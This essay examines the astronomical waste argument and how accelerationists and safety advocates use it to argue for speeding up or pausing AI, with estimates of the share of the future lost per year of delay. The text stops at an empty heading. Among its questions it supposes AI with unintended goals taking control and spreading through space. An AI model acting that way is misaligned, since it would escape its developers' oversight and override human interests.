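# Astronomical waste arguments for accelerating or pausing AI

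## What the astronomical waste argument says

The astronomical waste argument is a moral argument about what is lost by delaying expansion into space. It assumes that a technologically mature civilization could spread from Earth to other stars and support far more people, or other minds, than have ever lived. Until that happens, the stars' energy goes unused. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the argument and gave it its best-known form in 2003. People now bring it into disputes over artificial intelligence (AI), because advanced AI might make expansion into space possible much sooner, but might also kill everyone first.

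People on opposite sides of those disputes use the premise. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, advocates developing technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, one of its founding texts, urges civilization to seek energy beyond the solar system, where most of the usable energy lies, and warns that standing still would mean missing "huge potential benefits". Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the movement under the name Beff Jezos, said on the podcast Manifold in 2026 that nobody can estimate what humanity would give up by stopping AI now.

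People who worry more about safety draw the opposite conclusion from the size of the universe. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* is a reference entry on the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It says that new technologies cause most of the risk of a permanent catastrophe, so the speed of development matters mainly through its effect on that risk. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, an essay critical of both effective accelerationism and effective altruism, traces the movements' most significant disagreement to how dangerous they think artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as people) would be. If this is right, the size of the universe can't settle the disagreement, since both movements already accept it.

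Other critics reject the premise. In *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*, a review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, Tushnet (2026) objects that claims about the far future serve to justify putting energy and capital into AI now, when humanity's main problems are social. She repeats Becker's calculation that, if energy use kept growing at its present rate, humanity would need the output of every star in the observable universe within 3,700 years. This calculation is a good objection to the view that growth can go on forever, but a weaker one to Bostrom's argument, which requires only a large, finite stock of stars and some chance of reaching them.

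### Some terms

The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. If a good future is worth 1,000 units, raising its probability by one percentage point is worth 10 units, even though that future either happens or doesn't.

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Some people call it the "light cone", a physics term for the region reachable at up to the speed of light. The endowment is large in time as well as in space. Greaves and MacAskill note in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that humanity would have over 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammal species, that the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years, and that conventional stars will keep forming for trillions of years.

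An existential risk is the chance of an event that ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently destroys most of its potential. Examples include extinction and a terrible regime that permanently controls the world.

Moral views differ over whose welfare counts. On the impersonal view, everyone who might ever exist counts, including people whose existence depends on what the present generation chooses. On the person-affecting view, the interests that count are mainly those of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. The main part of Bostrom's argument assumes utilitarianism, a form of the impersonal view on which the right action is the one that produces the most total welfare.

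### How Bostrom counts the loss

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumes it has roughly 10^13 (ten trillion) stars. He then supposes that a civilization with very advanced nanotechnology builds a planet-sized computer at each star and runs it on the star's energy. He cites an estimate that each computer could perform 10^42 operations per second. Together, the computers could perform 10^55. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17 operations per second, or fewer, and Bostrom thinks that simulating a convincing environment for it would add little to this. The supercluster could therefore run 10^38 human minds at once.

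If a life lasts about a century, as his figures imply, 10^38 potential lives are lost for each century of delay. A century has about three billion seconds, so this is 10^29 lives per second, rounded up.

The large figure assumes that a person could exist in a computer, which not everyone believes. It holds only if the morally important properties of a brain, including consciousness, depend on how the brain functions and not on what it is made of. Bostrom therefore adds a second estimate for biological humans, with ten billion living around each star.

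| | Simulated minds | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the Virgo Supercluster | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| Minds or people per star | 10^25 | 10^10 |
| Total alive at one time | 10^38 | 10^23 |
| Cost of a century's delay, in potential lives | 10^38 | 10^23 |
| Cost of a second's delay, in potential lives | about 10^29 | over 10^13 |

*The astronomical sacrifice dilemma*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, puts the number of humans who have ever lived at around 10^11. On the figure for simulated minds, every second of delay loses a billion billion times that many potential lives.

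All the inputs are uncertain, and the ones about computing rest on machines that nobody has built. But only an enormous error would make the result small. If a brain needed a million times more computing power than Bostrom allows, a century of delay would still mean the loss of 10^32 lives. He also tried to estimate low. He doesn't rely on Milan Cirkovic's estimate of at least 10^46 lives per century, because it assumes that a civilization could have made productive use of all the energy now going to waste. He also leaves out everything beyond the supercluster, which is most of what a civilization could colonize. *Astronomical Waste* explains in a note that the larger the region, the less certain anyone can be that no other civilization will have reached parts of it first.

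### From speed to safety

Taken alone, these figures make speeding up technology look like the best thing anyone could work on. Someone who advanced technology just enough to bring colonization forward by one second would add more than 10^29 lives to the future, and Bostrom remarks that few philanthropic causes could hope to match that.

Bostrom then argues that a utilitarian who wants the most good lives should prioritize making eventual expansion more likely over making it happen sooner. The expected value of the cosmic future is roughly the probability that expansion happens multiplied by its value if it does. A delay reduces only that value, and not by much, because galaxies last for billions of years while human choices can realistically shift the start by years or decades. An existential catastrophe would eliminate all of the expected value. Bostrom summarizes his advice as "Minimize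 existential risk!" He claims that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. LessWrong's *astronomical waste* likewise explains that a year of waiting loses a great deal, but far less than losing the whole future would, so avoiding that total loss should come first.

Whether the future could hold 10^23 people at a time or 10^38, the same total multiplies both the loss from delay and the loss from risk, so it cancels when the two are compared. The choice between speed and safety depends on two fractions, the share of the future lost to delay and the change in the probability of getting there. A figure like 10^29 lives per second is therefore not in itself a reason to hurry. The big numbers do matter when comparing the far future with present-day causes such as poverty.

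Bostrom overstates his case in one place. He writes that if human actions have "even the slightest effect" on the probability of colonization, this will outweigh their effect on its timing. If a given reduction in risk is worth only a finite delay, that can't be literally true, because some reductions are too small to justify even a year's delay. A more serious limit on applying the argument to AI is that Bostrom wrote about technology in general and did not try to show that slower development is safer. His reasoning supports a pause only if the pause lowers existential risk, including the risk that society stalls and never leaves Earth, which would also lose nearly all of the future's potential value.

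### What the argument assumes about value

Bostrom thinks the same conclusion follows for non-utilitarians who value friendship, noble character or beauty as well as happiness, if they accept two assumptions. The first is that value adds up across people, so one person's good life doesn't count for less because many others also live well. The second is that a good life a million years from now counts as much as one today.

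He relaxes both conditions a little. A theory can also value diversity, which may grow more and more slowly as the population rises, as long as a significant part of the good remains additive. He would also accept some discounting of the future, though his argument can tolerate less of it than his brief remark suggests. At a constant discount rate of 1 percent a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts for about 10^-44 of a life today, which makes even the figure for simulated minds negligible. The same rate makes the future worth about 1 percent less if it starts a year later. A year of delay would then be about as bad as raising the risk of extinction from zero to 1 percent, which weakens the case for putting safety ahead of speed.

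Most utilitarians refuse to discount welfare in this way. Bostrom notes that they may have trouble maintaining this position if an action could affect infinitely many people, and he sets that case aside. He also assumes that the future lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption because a civilization able to colonize the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions.

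### When speed regains weight

The ranking of safety over speed is less secure on a person-affecting view, which holds that extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short and that people who never exist lose nothing. If nobody alive in 2003 would live long enough to benefit from space colonization, the roughly six billion people alive then would lose an average of some 40 years of life each in a sudden extinction. Bostrom considers a disaster of that size comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk becomes one very important aim among several.

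But some people now alive might survive that long. A cure for aging or a sudden burst of technological progress could come within their lifetimes, and Bostrom thinks it unreasonable to put the chance below, say, 1 percent, given how badly technological forecasts have done in the past. Those survivors might enjoy billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. It is unclear how much that would be worth to them. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with much less money, but suggests that extra years and mental powers may not lose their appeal as quickly as extra wealth does.

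Someone with a person-affecting view, which doesn't count the loss of people who would never exist, wants humanity to survive and the people alive now to live long enough to benefit from future technology. Some of those people will die of old age during each year spent making technology safer, so speed matters again. Deaths from aging must then be weighed against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models this trade-off for AI.

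### One phrase, two losses

In Bostrom's paper, astronomical waste is the value lost by expanding into space late. Many later writers use the phrase for the value lost by never expanding, or by expanding badly. The EA Forum entry gives examples from Carl Shulman, who writes of the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid wiped out humanity, and Siebe Rozendal, who says that extinction would be an astronomical waste. The entry suggests using "astronomical stakes" for the loss from failure and "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay. This distinction would be useful if people kept to it, but EA Global (2015), which organized Bostrom's own talk *Astronomical stakes*, described it as a talk about the opportunity costs of delayed technological development.

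*A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, by the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013), uses the name for an argument that, unlike the original, does not involve delay. Its first premise is that humanity's expected future influence is astronomically large. The expected value of the future is therefore also astronomically large, and maximizing humanity's long-term potential matters most. The second premise is that some actions reduce existential risk by more than a negligible amount. The conclusion is that what it is best to do depends primarily on how each action affects existential risk.

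Beckstead accepts the early steps of the argument but rejects the last. He argues that many things besides extinction could permanently change how the future goes, and calls these trajectory changes. His past examples include the rise of Christianity and the drafting of the US Constitution, which could easily have gone differently and were hard for later generations to undo. Preventing extinction matters more than making the future a millionth better, but working on it might still do less good, because the smaller improvement might be much easier to achieve. In a related piece, Beckstead adds that astronomical waste may consist of worse lives for future people rather than fewer future people.

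Bostrom replied to him by email that a civilization stuck forever in a radically worse condition already counts as an existential catastrophe. He conceded that the concept works best if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and that a more complicated calculation is needed if they range smoothly between the two. Both therefore think a lot depends on whether civilizations that survive long enough tend to end up in roughly the same good place, and neither claims to know whether they do.

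The double meaning causes confusion in arguments about AI. People can be right both when they say that pausing AI causes astronomical waste, meaning the loss of a small slice of the future, and when they say that rushing it risks astronomical waste, meaning the loss of nearly all of it. According to a separate EA Forum entry, some people favor faster development because every delay wastes resources, while others reply that where humanity ends up matters more than how fast it gets there.

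### Questions to ask of any such argument

Anyone who has to judge an appeal to cosmic stakes, for faster AI or for slower AI, needs answers to the following:

1. Does a civilization become better by using more energy and reaching more stars, or do these things matter only for the lives they support?
2. What share of the achievable future disappears for each year that expansion starts late?
3. Would slower AI postpone expansion at all, or does something else set the date?
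4. How large a cut in existential risk would make up for a year of delay?
5. How much risk does a delay remove in practice, and when does further waiting stop paying?
6. How does the answer change if only people alive today count?
7. If AI with goals that its developers never intended took control and spread through space, would that future be worth anything?
8. Would haste fix flawed values, or an unjust distribution of power, for a very long time?
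9. If one developer or country waits, does a rival end up in control of the reachable universe?
10. Which costs do advocates of speed leave out, and which do advocates of delay leave out?
11. What do the numbers come to for the slowdowns that people have actually proposed?

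## The accelerationist case from energy use and cosmic expansion

Verdon announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022, and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that he admits the announcement was partly a joke. That July, he and another pseudonymous poster, bayeslord, published a more serious statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Prominent investors soon adopted the label, including Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator.

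The founders usually combine three logically independent arguments against slowing AI. Verdon used all three when Steve Hsu, the physicist who hosts Manifold, asked what he says to people who fear that AI will kill everyone. Verdon said that progress follows from the laws of thermodynamics, that nobody can estimate what humanity would lose by stopping, and that shutting AI down would help people who want to concentrate power.

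### The Kardashev scale

The Kardashev scale, proposed by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev in 1964, sorts civilizations into three types by how much energy they use per second. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later spaced the types evenly, so that each uses ten billion times the power of the one below, and added a formula for the values in between: K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, which puts it at roughly 0.73.

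| Type | What the civilization commands | Kardashev's figure (watts) | Sagan's figure (watts) | Sagan's figure as a multiple of present human use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | A planet | 4 × 10^12 | 10^16 | 500 |
| II | A star | 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 5 trillion |
| III | A galaxy | 4 × 10^37 | 10^36 | 5 × 10^22 |

Kardashev set Type I at about what humanity used in his own day. People now usually mean something nearer to Sagan's figure.

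Verdon treats the scale as a measure of how good a civilization is, as well as how big. On Manifold he calls it the one metric of progress, and he measures it by the free energy (energy that can do work) that a civilization captures to maintain itself and grow. He advises a young engineer to find whatever work would move civilization up the scale fastest.

The energy target in Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is close to Type I on the Kardashev scale, though the manifesto never mentions the scale. Andreessen wants everyone to reach the energy use "we" have, presumably meaning Americans, and then wants everyone's use to rise a thousandfold. An American uses about 10 kilowatts on average, counting industry and transport. A thousand times that for eight billion people is 8 × 10^16 watts, or about 1.09 on Sagan's formula. Andreessen also expects the population to pass 50 billion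 and to keep growing as people settle other planets. He argues that more energy would let more people live better lives, but he makes no argument from thermodynamics and doesn't claim that each year of delay wastes part of the cosmos.

### The argument from thermodynamics

Verdon once contrasted himself with AI developers who want to build a god in the human image, saying that e/acc was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us", a line that opens the interview in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* gives the longer version. Matter tends to rearrange itself so as to capture energy from its surroundings. Life arose this way, and evolution and intelligence made it better at finding energy. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many minds, and capitalism directs resources to the ones that are useful to civilization. AI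 would continue the sequence, and so would expansion into space in search of more energy. As an argument against slowing AI, this comes to:

1. The laws of thermodynamics favor arrangements of matter that capture more free energy and use it up.
2. Life, intelligence and markets are such arrangements, and advanced AI spreading through space would be a more powerful one.
3. People should help along what the laws of physics favor.
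4. Slowing AI holds the process back.
5. So people shouldn't slow AI.

The obvious problem is the step from what physics favors to what people should do. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the 18th century that facts about how things are don't by themselves establish how things ought to be. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024) raises this objection even though it endorses much of Verdon's picture of how complex systems grow. It points out that free energy can do useful work, but what counts as useful depends on who is judging. An AI could rearrange every atom in the solar system into an intricate crystal. That state of matter would be extraordinarily unlikely and highly ordered, but it's hard to see what would be good about it.

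Verdon has two replies. On Manifold he argues that pleasure and pain are only rough signals of whether a creature is likely to survive, and that people who try to maximize pleasure directly end up with slot machines, drugs and endless short videos. He says it would be better to measure persistence, which the signals track, and that physics offers an objective way to do it. This is a fair criticism of the view that only pleasure matters, but it doesn't show that persistence matters more. Pain may well have evolved because it kept our ancestors alive, but most people would still rather have a good life than a long and miserable one. Verdon also says that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics, but goodness isn't one either, so this objection would also rule out his own standard.

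His better reply is that people face a choice to "accelerate or die", because groups that adapt slowly lose out to groups that adapt quickly. This avoids Hume's objection by starting from something the listener already wants. If you want your children, your country or your ideas to have a place in the future, and only fast movers will have one, you have a reason to move fast. But that reason depends on whether acceleration would preserve what you care about. Hsu raised the case of someone who wants humans to stay in charge and thinks nothing could make up for their disappearance. Verdon answered that evolution gave us this bias and that we should try to look at the competition from outside. This gives no reason to hurry to someone who thinks AI might end humanity and doesn't want that to happen.

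Verdon's own work also suggests that energy use isn't really what he values. His company, Extropic, designs chips meant to run AI on far less power, and he hopes for 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. A civilization that achieved this while using the same amount of energy would stay at the same point on the Kardashev scale. Verdon would still count it as an enormous advance, because his ultimate good is watts multiplied by intelligence per watt. That is a more sensible measure than energy alone, but choosing it is a judgment about what is worth having, and that judgment doesn't follow from the second law of thermodynamics.

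### What dissipative adaptation shows

The physics supports the argument less than the *Notes* claims. Dissipative adaptation is the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that when an outside source keeps pushing energy through a collection of particles, they may drift into arrangements that absorb and release that energy especially well, because changes that give off a lot of heat are hard to undo. The Penn Program in Environmental Humanities' *Fuel Cuts, Part 2* traces the idea to Ilya Prigogine's work on systems far from equilibrium and describes results from 2017 that support England's account of how life began. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post, identifies one of England's papers as the source of the e/acc claim.

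The *Notes* says that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. The exponential comes from a theorem about small systems in contact with their surroundings at a temperature T:

probability of a change / probability of its exact reversal = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat that the change gives off and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A change that gives off 10 kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. The theorem therefore explains why some changes are rarely reversed. It isn't enough to rank possible futures by likelihood, because the probability of reaching a state also depends on how easy it is to get there. A dry log would give off a lot of heat if it burned, but it can lie in a shed for decades because nothing sets it alight.

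England was more cautious about his idea than his admirers. A comment under *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes a 2015 paper in which he wrote that it should seem "too simple an idea to be true", partly because his short account had passed over rare events that give off much less heat than average. Even if fully confirmed, the idea would only describe which structures tend to form in matter under a steady flow of energy. A forecast about AI and galaxies would require many further assumptions about economics, engineering and politics. The Foundation for American Innovation essay adds that thermodynamics may allow a range of outcomes, some much friendlier to humans than others. If so, someone can accept everything the *Notes* says about energy and still want to develop AI slowly enough to choose among those outcomes.

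Verdon's claim to Hsu that people don't have the power to stop progress doesn't help his case either. If he is right, a pause can't do the cosmic damage he fears. He could say that the outcome is certain and that only its date and the suffering before it can change. But that argument no longer relies on thermodynamics, and he needs another one about what would be lost through delay.

### A recent academic version

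Zhu and Zhu (2026) have since made the same argument in an academic preprint, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*. Asked whether people should halt the growth of AI, the preprint answers "an unequivocal no". They argue that systems through which energy flows naturally evolve to increase that flow, that intelligence is the latest stage of this process, and that a system that stops adapting eventually dies. They present this as a conclusion from first principles and cite nothing for it in that section. The argument has the same gap as the *Notes*, because the tendency of living things to grow doesn't show that any particular growth is good for them, and temporarily halting one technology is very different from a civilization ceasing to adapt.

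What makes the preprint interesting is that it ends up rejecting the accelerationist program. Nearly all the energy that people use on Earth turns into heat, and the planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Zhu and Zhu therefore keep an account of it:

total heat = present heat − heat that AI saves elsewhere + heat from running AI

They expect the savings to dominate at first. They estimate that planning better routes for the world's roughly 40,000 large cargo ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing and save tens of thousands of tons of fuel. Later, they expect cheap production to raise demand and AI's own heat to overtake the savings. Of the four paths they compare, the accelerationist one pushes energy use as close as possible to the most the planet can bear. They reject it because a single unforeseen shock, such as a large solar flare, could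 push the system past that limit. They prefer to hold total heat at or below today's level and eventually move computing into space.

Zhu and Zhu give no figure for the planet's limit, and their curves are illustrations not based on data. Present human energy use is only about 0.02 percent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, so waste heat is a distant problem unless energy use grows enormously. Accelerationists want that growth. If the whole of Andreessen's thousandfold increase came from the nuclear fission and fusion he recommends, and people used it on Earth, it would release about two-thirds as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun. A civilization that wants to grow much beyond Type I therefore has to use most of the additional energy away from its home planet. This is a real reason to care about space, but it doesn't determine how soon to go.

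### The argument from lost years

A second argument does without any claim about what physics wants. It is the accelerationist use of astronomical waste:

1. The reachable universe contains a vast amount of free energy, which an advanced civilization could turn into something valuable.
2. Much of the energy that nobody uses in a given year is lost for good.
3. Slowing AI by a year would make expansion start about a year later.
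4. What the universe loses in that year is worth more than anything the slowdown would gain.
5. So people shouldn't slow AI.

The first two premises are fairly safe for anyone who accepts Bostrom's picture of the future, since uncollected starlight disperses into space. The other two are doubtful, and the founding texts do little to support them. Verdon talks about "unlimited upside" in the universe and says intelligence is the way to reach it, because problems such as nuclear fusion and making Mars habitable are too hard for the engineers we have. This is a good reason to want more intelligence at some point, but it doesn't show how much would be lost by getting it a year later.

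Calling the upside unlimited further weakens the accelerationist case. If the future's value were infinite, it would still be infinite after a year's delay, so the delay would cause no measurable loss. If the value is finite, its size cancels out of the comparison between delay and risk, as in Bostrom's argument. Accelerationists would then have to estimate the share of the future lost per year of delay and how much safety that year would add, and show that AI determines when cosmic expansion begins.

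Hsu and Verdon's example shows how easily an argument about a short delay can turn into one about a permanent ban. They discuss Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which humanity bans thinking machines on pain of death and goes without them for thousands of years. Hsu concludes that we give up unfathomable gains if we never allow a superintelligence to exist, and Verdon agrees. Most people who want a pause are not asking for a permanent ban, and the loss from never building a superintelligence can't be used as the loss from building it a year later.

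Andreessen does argue that delay causes harm, but to people alive now. He writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented through better medicine or safer cars, and that preventing such AI is a form of murder. Medical and accident statistics could in principle test this claim, and the number of stars does not strengthen it.

### The argument from stagnation and control

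The founders' most serious argument is about a pause that never ends. Hsu sets out most of the steps on Manifold, and Verdon fills in the rest:

1. A slowdown works only if somebody can stop AI development everywhere, since otherwise whoever keeps building wins.
2. Stopping it everywhere takes a world authority with control over computers, laboratories and research.
3. Such an authority would attract people who want power, and they would use it to make their control permanent.
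4. Under permanent control, civilization would stop advancing, and would either never leave Earth or fall to some disaster that better technology could have prevented.
5. So slowing AI risks the whole cosmic future.

Verdon's example of such a disaster is an asteroid striking a stagnant Earth. He also imagines the authority using its own AI to manufacture public consent, leaving only the illusion of democracy. Andreessen also names stagnation as an enemy, along with central planning and the precautionary principle.

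Unlike the argument from lost years, this one concerns the loss of nearly all the future's value. Permanent tyranny is an existential risk, so Bostrom's advice applies to it as much as to extinction. Accelerationists who use this argument therefore accept their opponents' way of deciding the question, and they have to show that a slowdown would raise the chance of permanent stagnation by more than it would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe.

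The *Notes* supports the argument with general claims about control: regulators work from simple models of a complicated world, information degrades on its way to the top of a hierarchy, and whoever corrupts the top controls the whole hierarchy. It also cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. It argues that central control slows adaptation by reducing variety.

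This is largely true where failures stay small. Start-ups can try a thousand ideas because 900 of them can fail without hurting anyone else much. But natural selection improves a population by killing off its worse-adapted members, and there is only one human civilization, so an experiment that ends it leaves nothing to select from. Hsu raised a version of this objection on the podcast, suggesting that critics would welcome variety if they could cut off the outcomes that are terrible for humans. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade", because the extreme outcomes are also where breakthroughs come from. He doesn't explain why the good extremes and the bad ones must come together. Drug trials stop many dangerous medicines and still let through some remarkable ones, though they slow things down. He also compares acceleration to investing, where people who take calculated risks see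 their money compound, but that only works for investors who never lose everything.

The step from control to permanent stagnation needs the most evidence. Andreessen's best historical case is nuclear power. In 1973, President Nixon called for 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000, but the country never built them, which Andreessen blames on excessive caution. This is a fair example of how fear can hold back a useful technology for decades, but it is weak evidence for permanent stagnation, because France built a large nuclear industry anyway and China is building one now. Evidence that restrictions on a technology tend to spread worldwide and outlive the people who imposed them would support the argument. So would a reason why AI would make restrictions last when earlier ones didn't.

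Verdon's other remarks suggest that a pause is less likely to be permanent. He thinks that if the United States and China agreed to pause, both would carry on in secret, and that some rebellious group would always keep building. Such a pause may fail to make anyone safer, but it won't freeze civilization forever. His best answer would be that the danger lies in enforcement, as governments put more and more people under surveillance. That is a good reason to examine closely how a particular pause would work and when it would end, but a weaker reason to oppose every pause, including a short one with a fixed end date that covers only a few very large computing projects.

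Verdon says that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power between one company or country and the rest, and he accuses the AI company Anthropic of building the kind of single dominant system he fears. He wants open-source AI to spread the power. If he is right about the gap, a race, like a pause, could produce a permanent ruler, and comparing the two risks would require estimates of both. He told the podcast that he once wanted no central authority at all and now thinks some balance is necessary, although he still wants no AI regulation for now.

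### Whether humans are part of the future

Accelerationists disagree about who would settle other stars. In a discussion recorded in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon described his early outlook as "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist". The *Notes* expresses no particular loyalty to biological life and predicts that intelligence will have to move into machines to spread to other stars. It tells readers not to worry about creating intelligent but unconscious machines, because conscious ones would outcompete them. It offers no evidence for this claim, which matters a great deal because machines that feel nothing might fill a galaxy without making anyone's life better.

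By 2026 Verdon was stressing partnership between humans and AI. He told Manifold that humans needn't leave their brains behind and that AI could help them improve their own biology. He expects some people to stay biological, others to merge with machines, and some machines to have no tie to humans, and he says he is at peace with all of these paths. According to The New Atlantis, he and bayeslord have repeatedly said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare. So they accept machine successors while still supporting efforts to make AI safe for people alive now.

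Nick Land, the philosopher whose earlier accelerationism influenced the founders, is much bleaker, and has written that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Andreessen lists Land, Verdon and bayeslord among the patron saints of his manifesto, but he writes that "All the machines work for us" and describes a future with many more people. According to the Foundation for American Innovation essay, most rank-and-file supporters probably agree with him and think of AI as a tool. They can't defend that future with Verdon's argument alone, because a galaxy of machines would score the same on the Kardashev scale whether or not any humans were left.

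## How much of the cosmic future one year of delay costs

According to *the astronomical sacrifice dilemma*, Bostrom's figures imply that waiting a tenth of an attosecond, about as long as light takes to cross a quarter of a hydrogen atom, would lose as many potential lives as there are people on Earth. But if the civilization Bostrom imagines could last five billion years, it would contain about 10^46 lives. The eight billion lost would be less than one part in 10^36 of that total.

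To turn a loss like this into a fraction, divide it by the value of the whole future, counted in the same units. The yearly loss fraction, c, is the result for a delay of one year:

c = value lost if expansion starts a year later / total value if it starts on time

This estimate includes only the loss from delay itself, not any change in the chance that expansion happens at all or any catastrophe during the extra year.

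### Why the fraction is so small

Suppose the stars will shine for another ten billion years and a civilization could use their light at a steady rate. If it arrives a year late, it misses one of those ten billion years, so the fraction lost, c, is 1 in 10 billion. The loss from galaxies drifting out of reach is similar. Anything leaving Earth today could reach galaxies at most about 16.5 billion light years away, and the expansion of space brings that limit closer by about one light year per year. A small percentage drop in a sphere's radius reduces its volume by about three times that percentage, so the reachable volume falls each year by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or 1 in 5.5 billion. In both cases, c is roughly one divided by the number of years the resources last or stay reachable.

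### Published estimates

People debating whether to speed up AI often put c at about 1 in 10 billion. Paul Christiano (2013), an AI safety researcher, argued in a blog post that this is an upper limit. He reasoned that because the universe has lasted for more than ten billion years, it would be surprising if natural processes were now destroying much more than a ten-billionth of its value each year. This is a sensible first guess, but it isn't a strict limit, and a direct calculation gives a somewhat larger number.

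In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated the fraction lost per year from the shrinking of the reachable region and got about 1 in 5 billion. He had already used the figure in *The Precipice* (2020), where he denied that the loss of whole galaxies calls for a "grand strategy of haste". The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives the same limit for the reachable region as Ord. Bostrom gave no yearly fraction in 2003, but his claim that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years implies that this fraction, c, is below 1 in a billion.

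An anonymous spreadsheet, *Some simple rough estimates of the cost of time lost*, arrives at a fraction very close to Ord's from very different inputs. It assumes that an average galaxy has only 100 million stars, which gives 2.9 × 10^17 stars within reach, compared with Ord's estimate of 10^21 to 10^23. It therefore estimates that about two stars move out of reach every second, while Ord estimates thousands. The yearly loss is still about 1 in 4.8 billion of the spreadsheet's total. The number of stars per galaxy affects the loss and the total equally, so even a large error in it doesn't change the fraction.

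The estimates differ partly because they count different losses. Ord counts only the galaxies that move out of reach. He thinks the starlight wasted during a delay may hardly matter, because stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent. A civilization that could use such a process would lose almost nothing from the wasted starlight. If starlight were the only energy it could use, the two losses would add up. With stars that shine for ten billion years, c would be 1 in 5 billion for the galaxies plus 1 in 10 billion for the starlight, or about 1 in 3.3 billion.

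Ord's figure also depends on the standard view that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, and he says the limits would need recalculating if this view is wrong. The figure depends much less on how fast ships can travel, since the proportion lost to a year's delay is nearly the same at any speed from 2 percent of the speed of light up to the speed of light itself.

For longer delays, you can multiply c, the fraction lost to one year of delay, by the number of years. A ten-year delay would lose about 1 part in 500 million. Ord calculates that a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of 100 million years about 2 percent. The multiplication still works for a billion years, which would lose about 20 percent, but not for ten billion, which would lose about 80 percent.

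### The same year as lives, stars and a share

If there are 10^22 reachable stars, the middle of Ord's range, a year's delay puts 1 in 5 billion of them, or two trillion stars, out of reach. If each star could support ten billion people (Bostrom's estimate for biological humans) for ten billion years, and each person lived for a century, there would be 10^18 lives per star. A year's delay would then prevent 2 × 10^30 of a possible 10^40 lives.

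The table repeats the calculation with two of the assumptions changed. In the middle column, each star supports 10^25 simulated minds. In the last column, ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light, so they can reach a tenth of the distance and a thousandth of the stars.

| | Biological humans, fastest ships | Simulated minds, fastest ships | Biological humans, slower ships |
|---|---|---|---|
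| Stars within reach | 10^22 | 10^22 | 10^19 |
| Lives in the whole future | 10^40 | 10^55 | 10^37 |
| Stars lost to a year's delay | 2 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^9 |
| Lives lost to a year's delay | 2 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^45 | 2 × 10^27 |
| Share lost to a year's delay | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 5 billion |

The number of lives lost varies by a factor of a billion billion across the table, while the share stays the same.

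The share of the future lost is the figure to use when choosing between two risky options. Suppose a government can build advanced AI now, with an 80 percent chance that humanity survives and expands into space, or a year later, with an 80.1 percent chance. If humanity survives, the delay loses 2 × 10^30 of 10^40 possible lives. But the extra tenth of a percentage point adds 10^37 expected lives, about six million times the expected loss from the delay. Waiting looks like the worse option only when its loss is stated in lives and its benefit in percentage points.

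Someone who wants to wait could use the same trick and say that rushing risks 10^40 lives while waiting delays the future by only a year. That comparison is just as unfair, because it sets the whole future against a period of time and leaves out how much the year would reduce the risk. A fair comparison can use lives, stars or percentages, as long as it uses the same unit on both sides and multiplies the stakes by the change in probability.

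*Some simple rough estimates of the cost of time lost* compares the two stars lost every second to cosmic expansion with the expected 27 million stars saved by each second of work on existential risk. The 27 million figure assumes that such work could cut the yearly risk from 0.5 to 0.1 percent during a dangerous century. The author calls the assumptions behind it implausible and warns that it could be off by orders of magnitude. Even if it were ten thousand times too high, the work would save over a thousand times as many stars as the delay would lose.

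Ord also says that improving what civilization does in each galaxy by 1 part in 5 billion would make up for a year's delay, as would making its ships faster by the same proportion. He overstates the speed increase needed, which is only a third as large because the reachable volume grows with the cube of the ships' speed.

### Fixed and moving end dates

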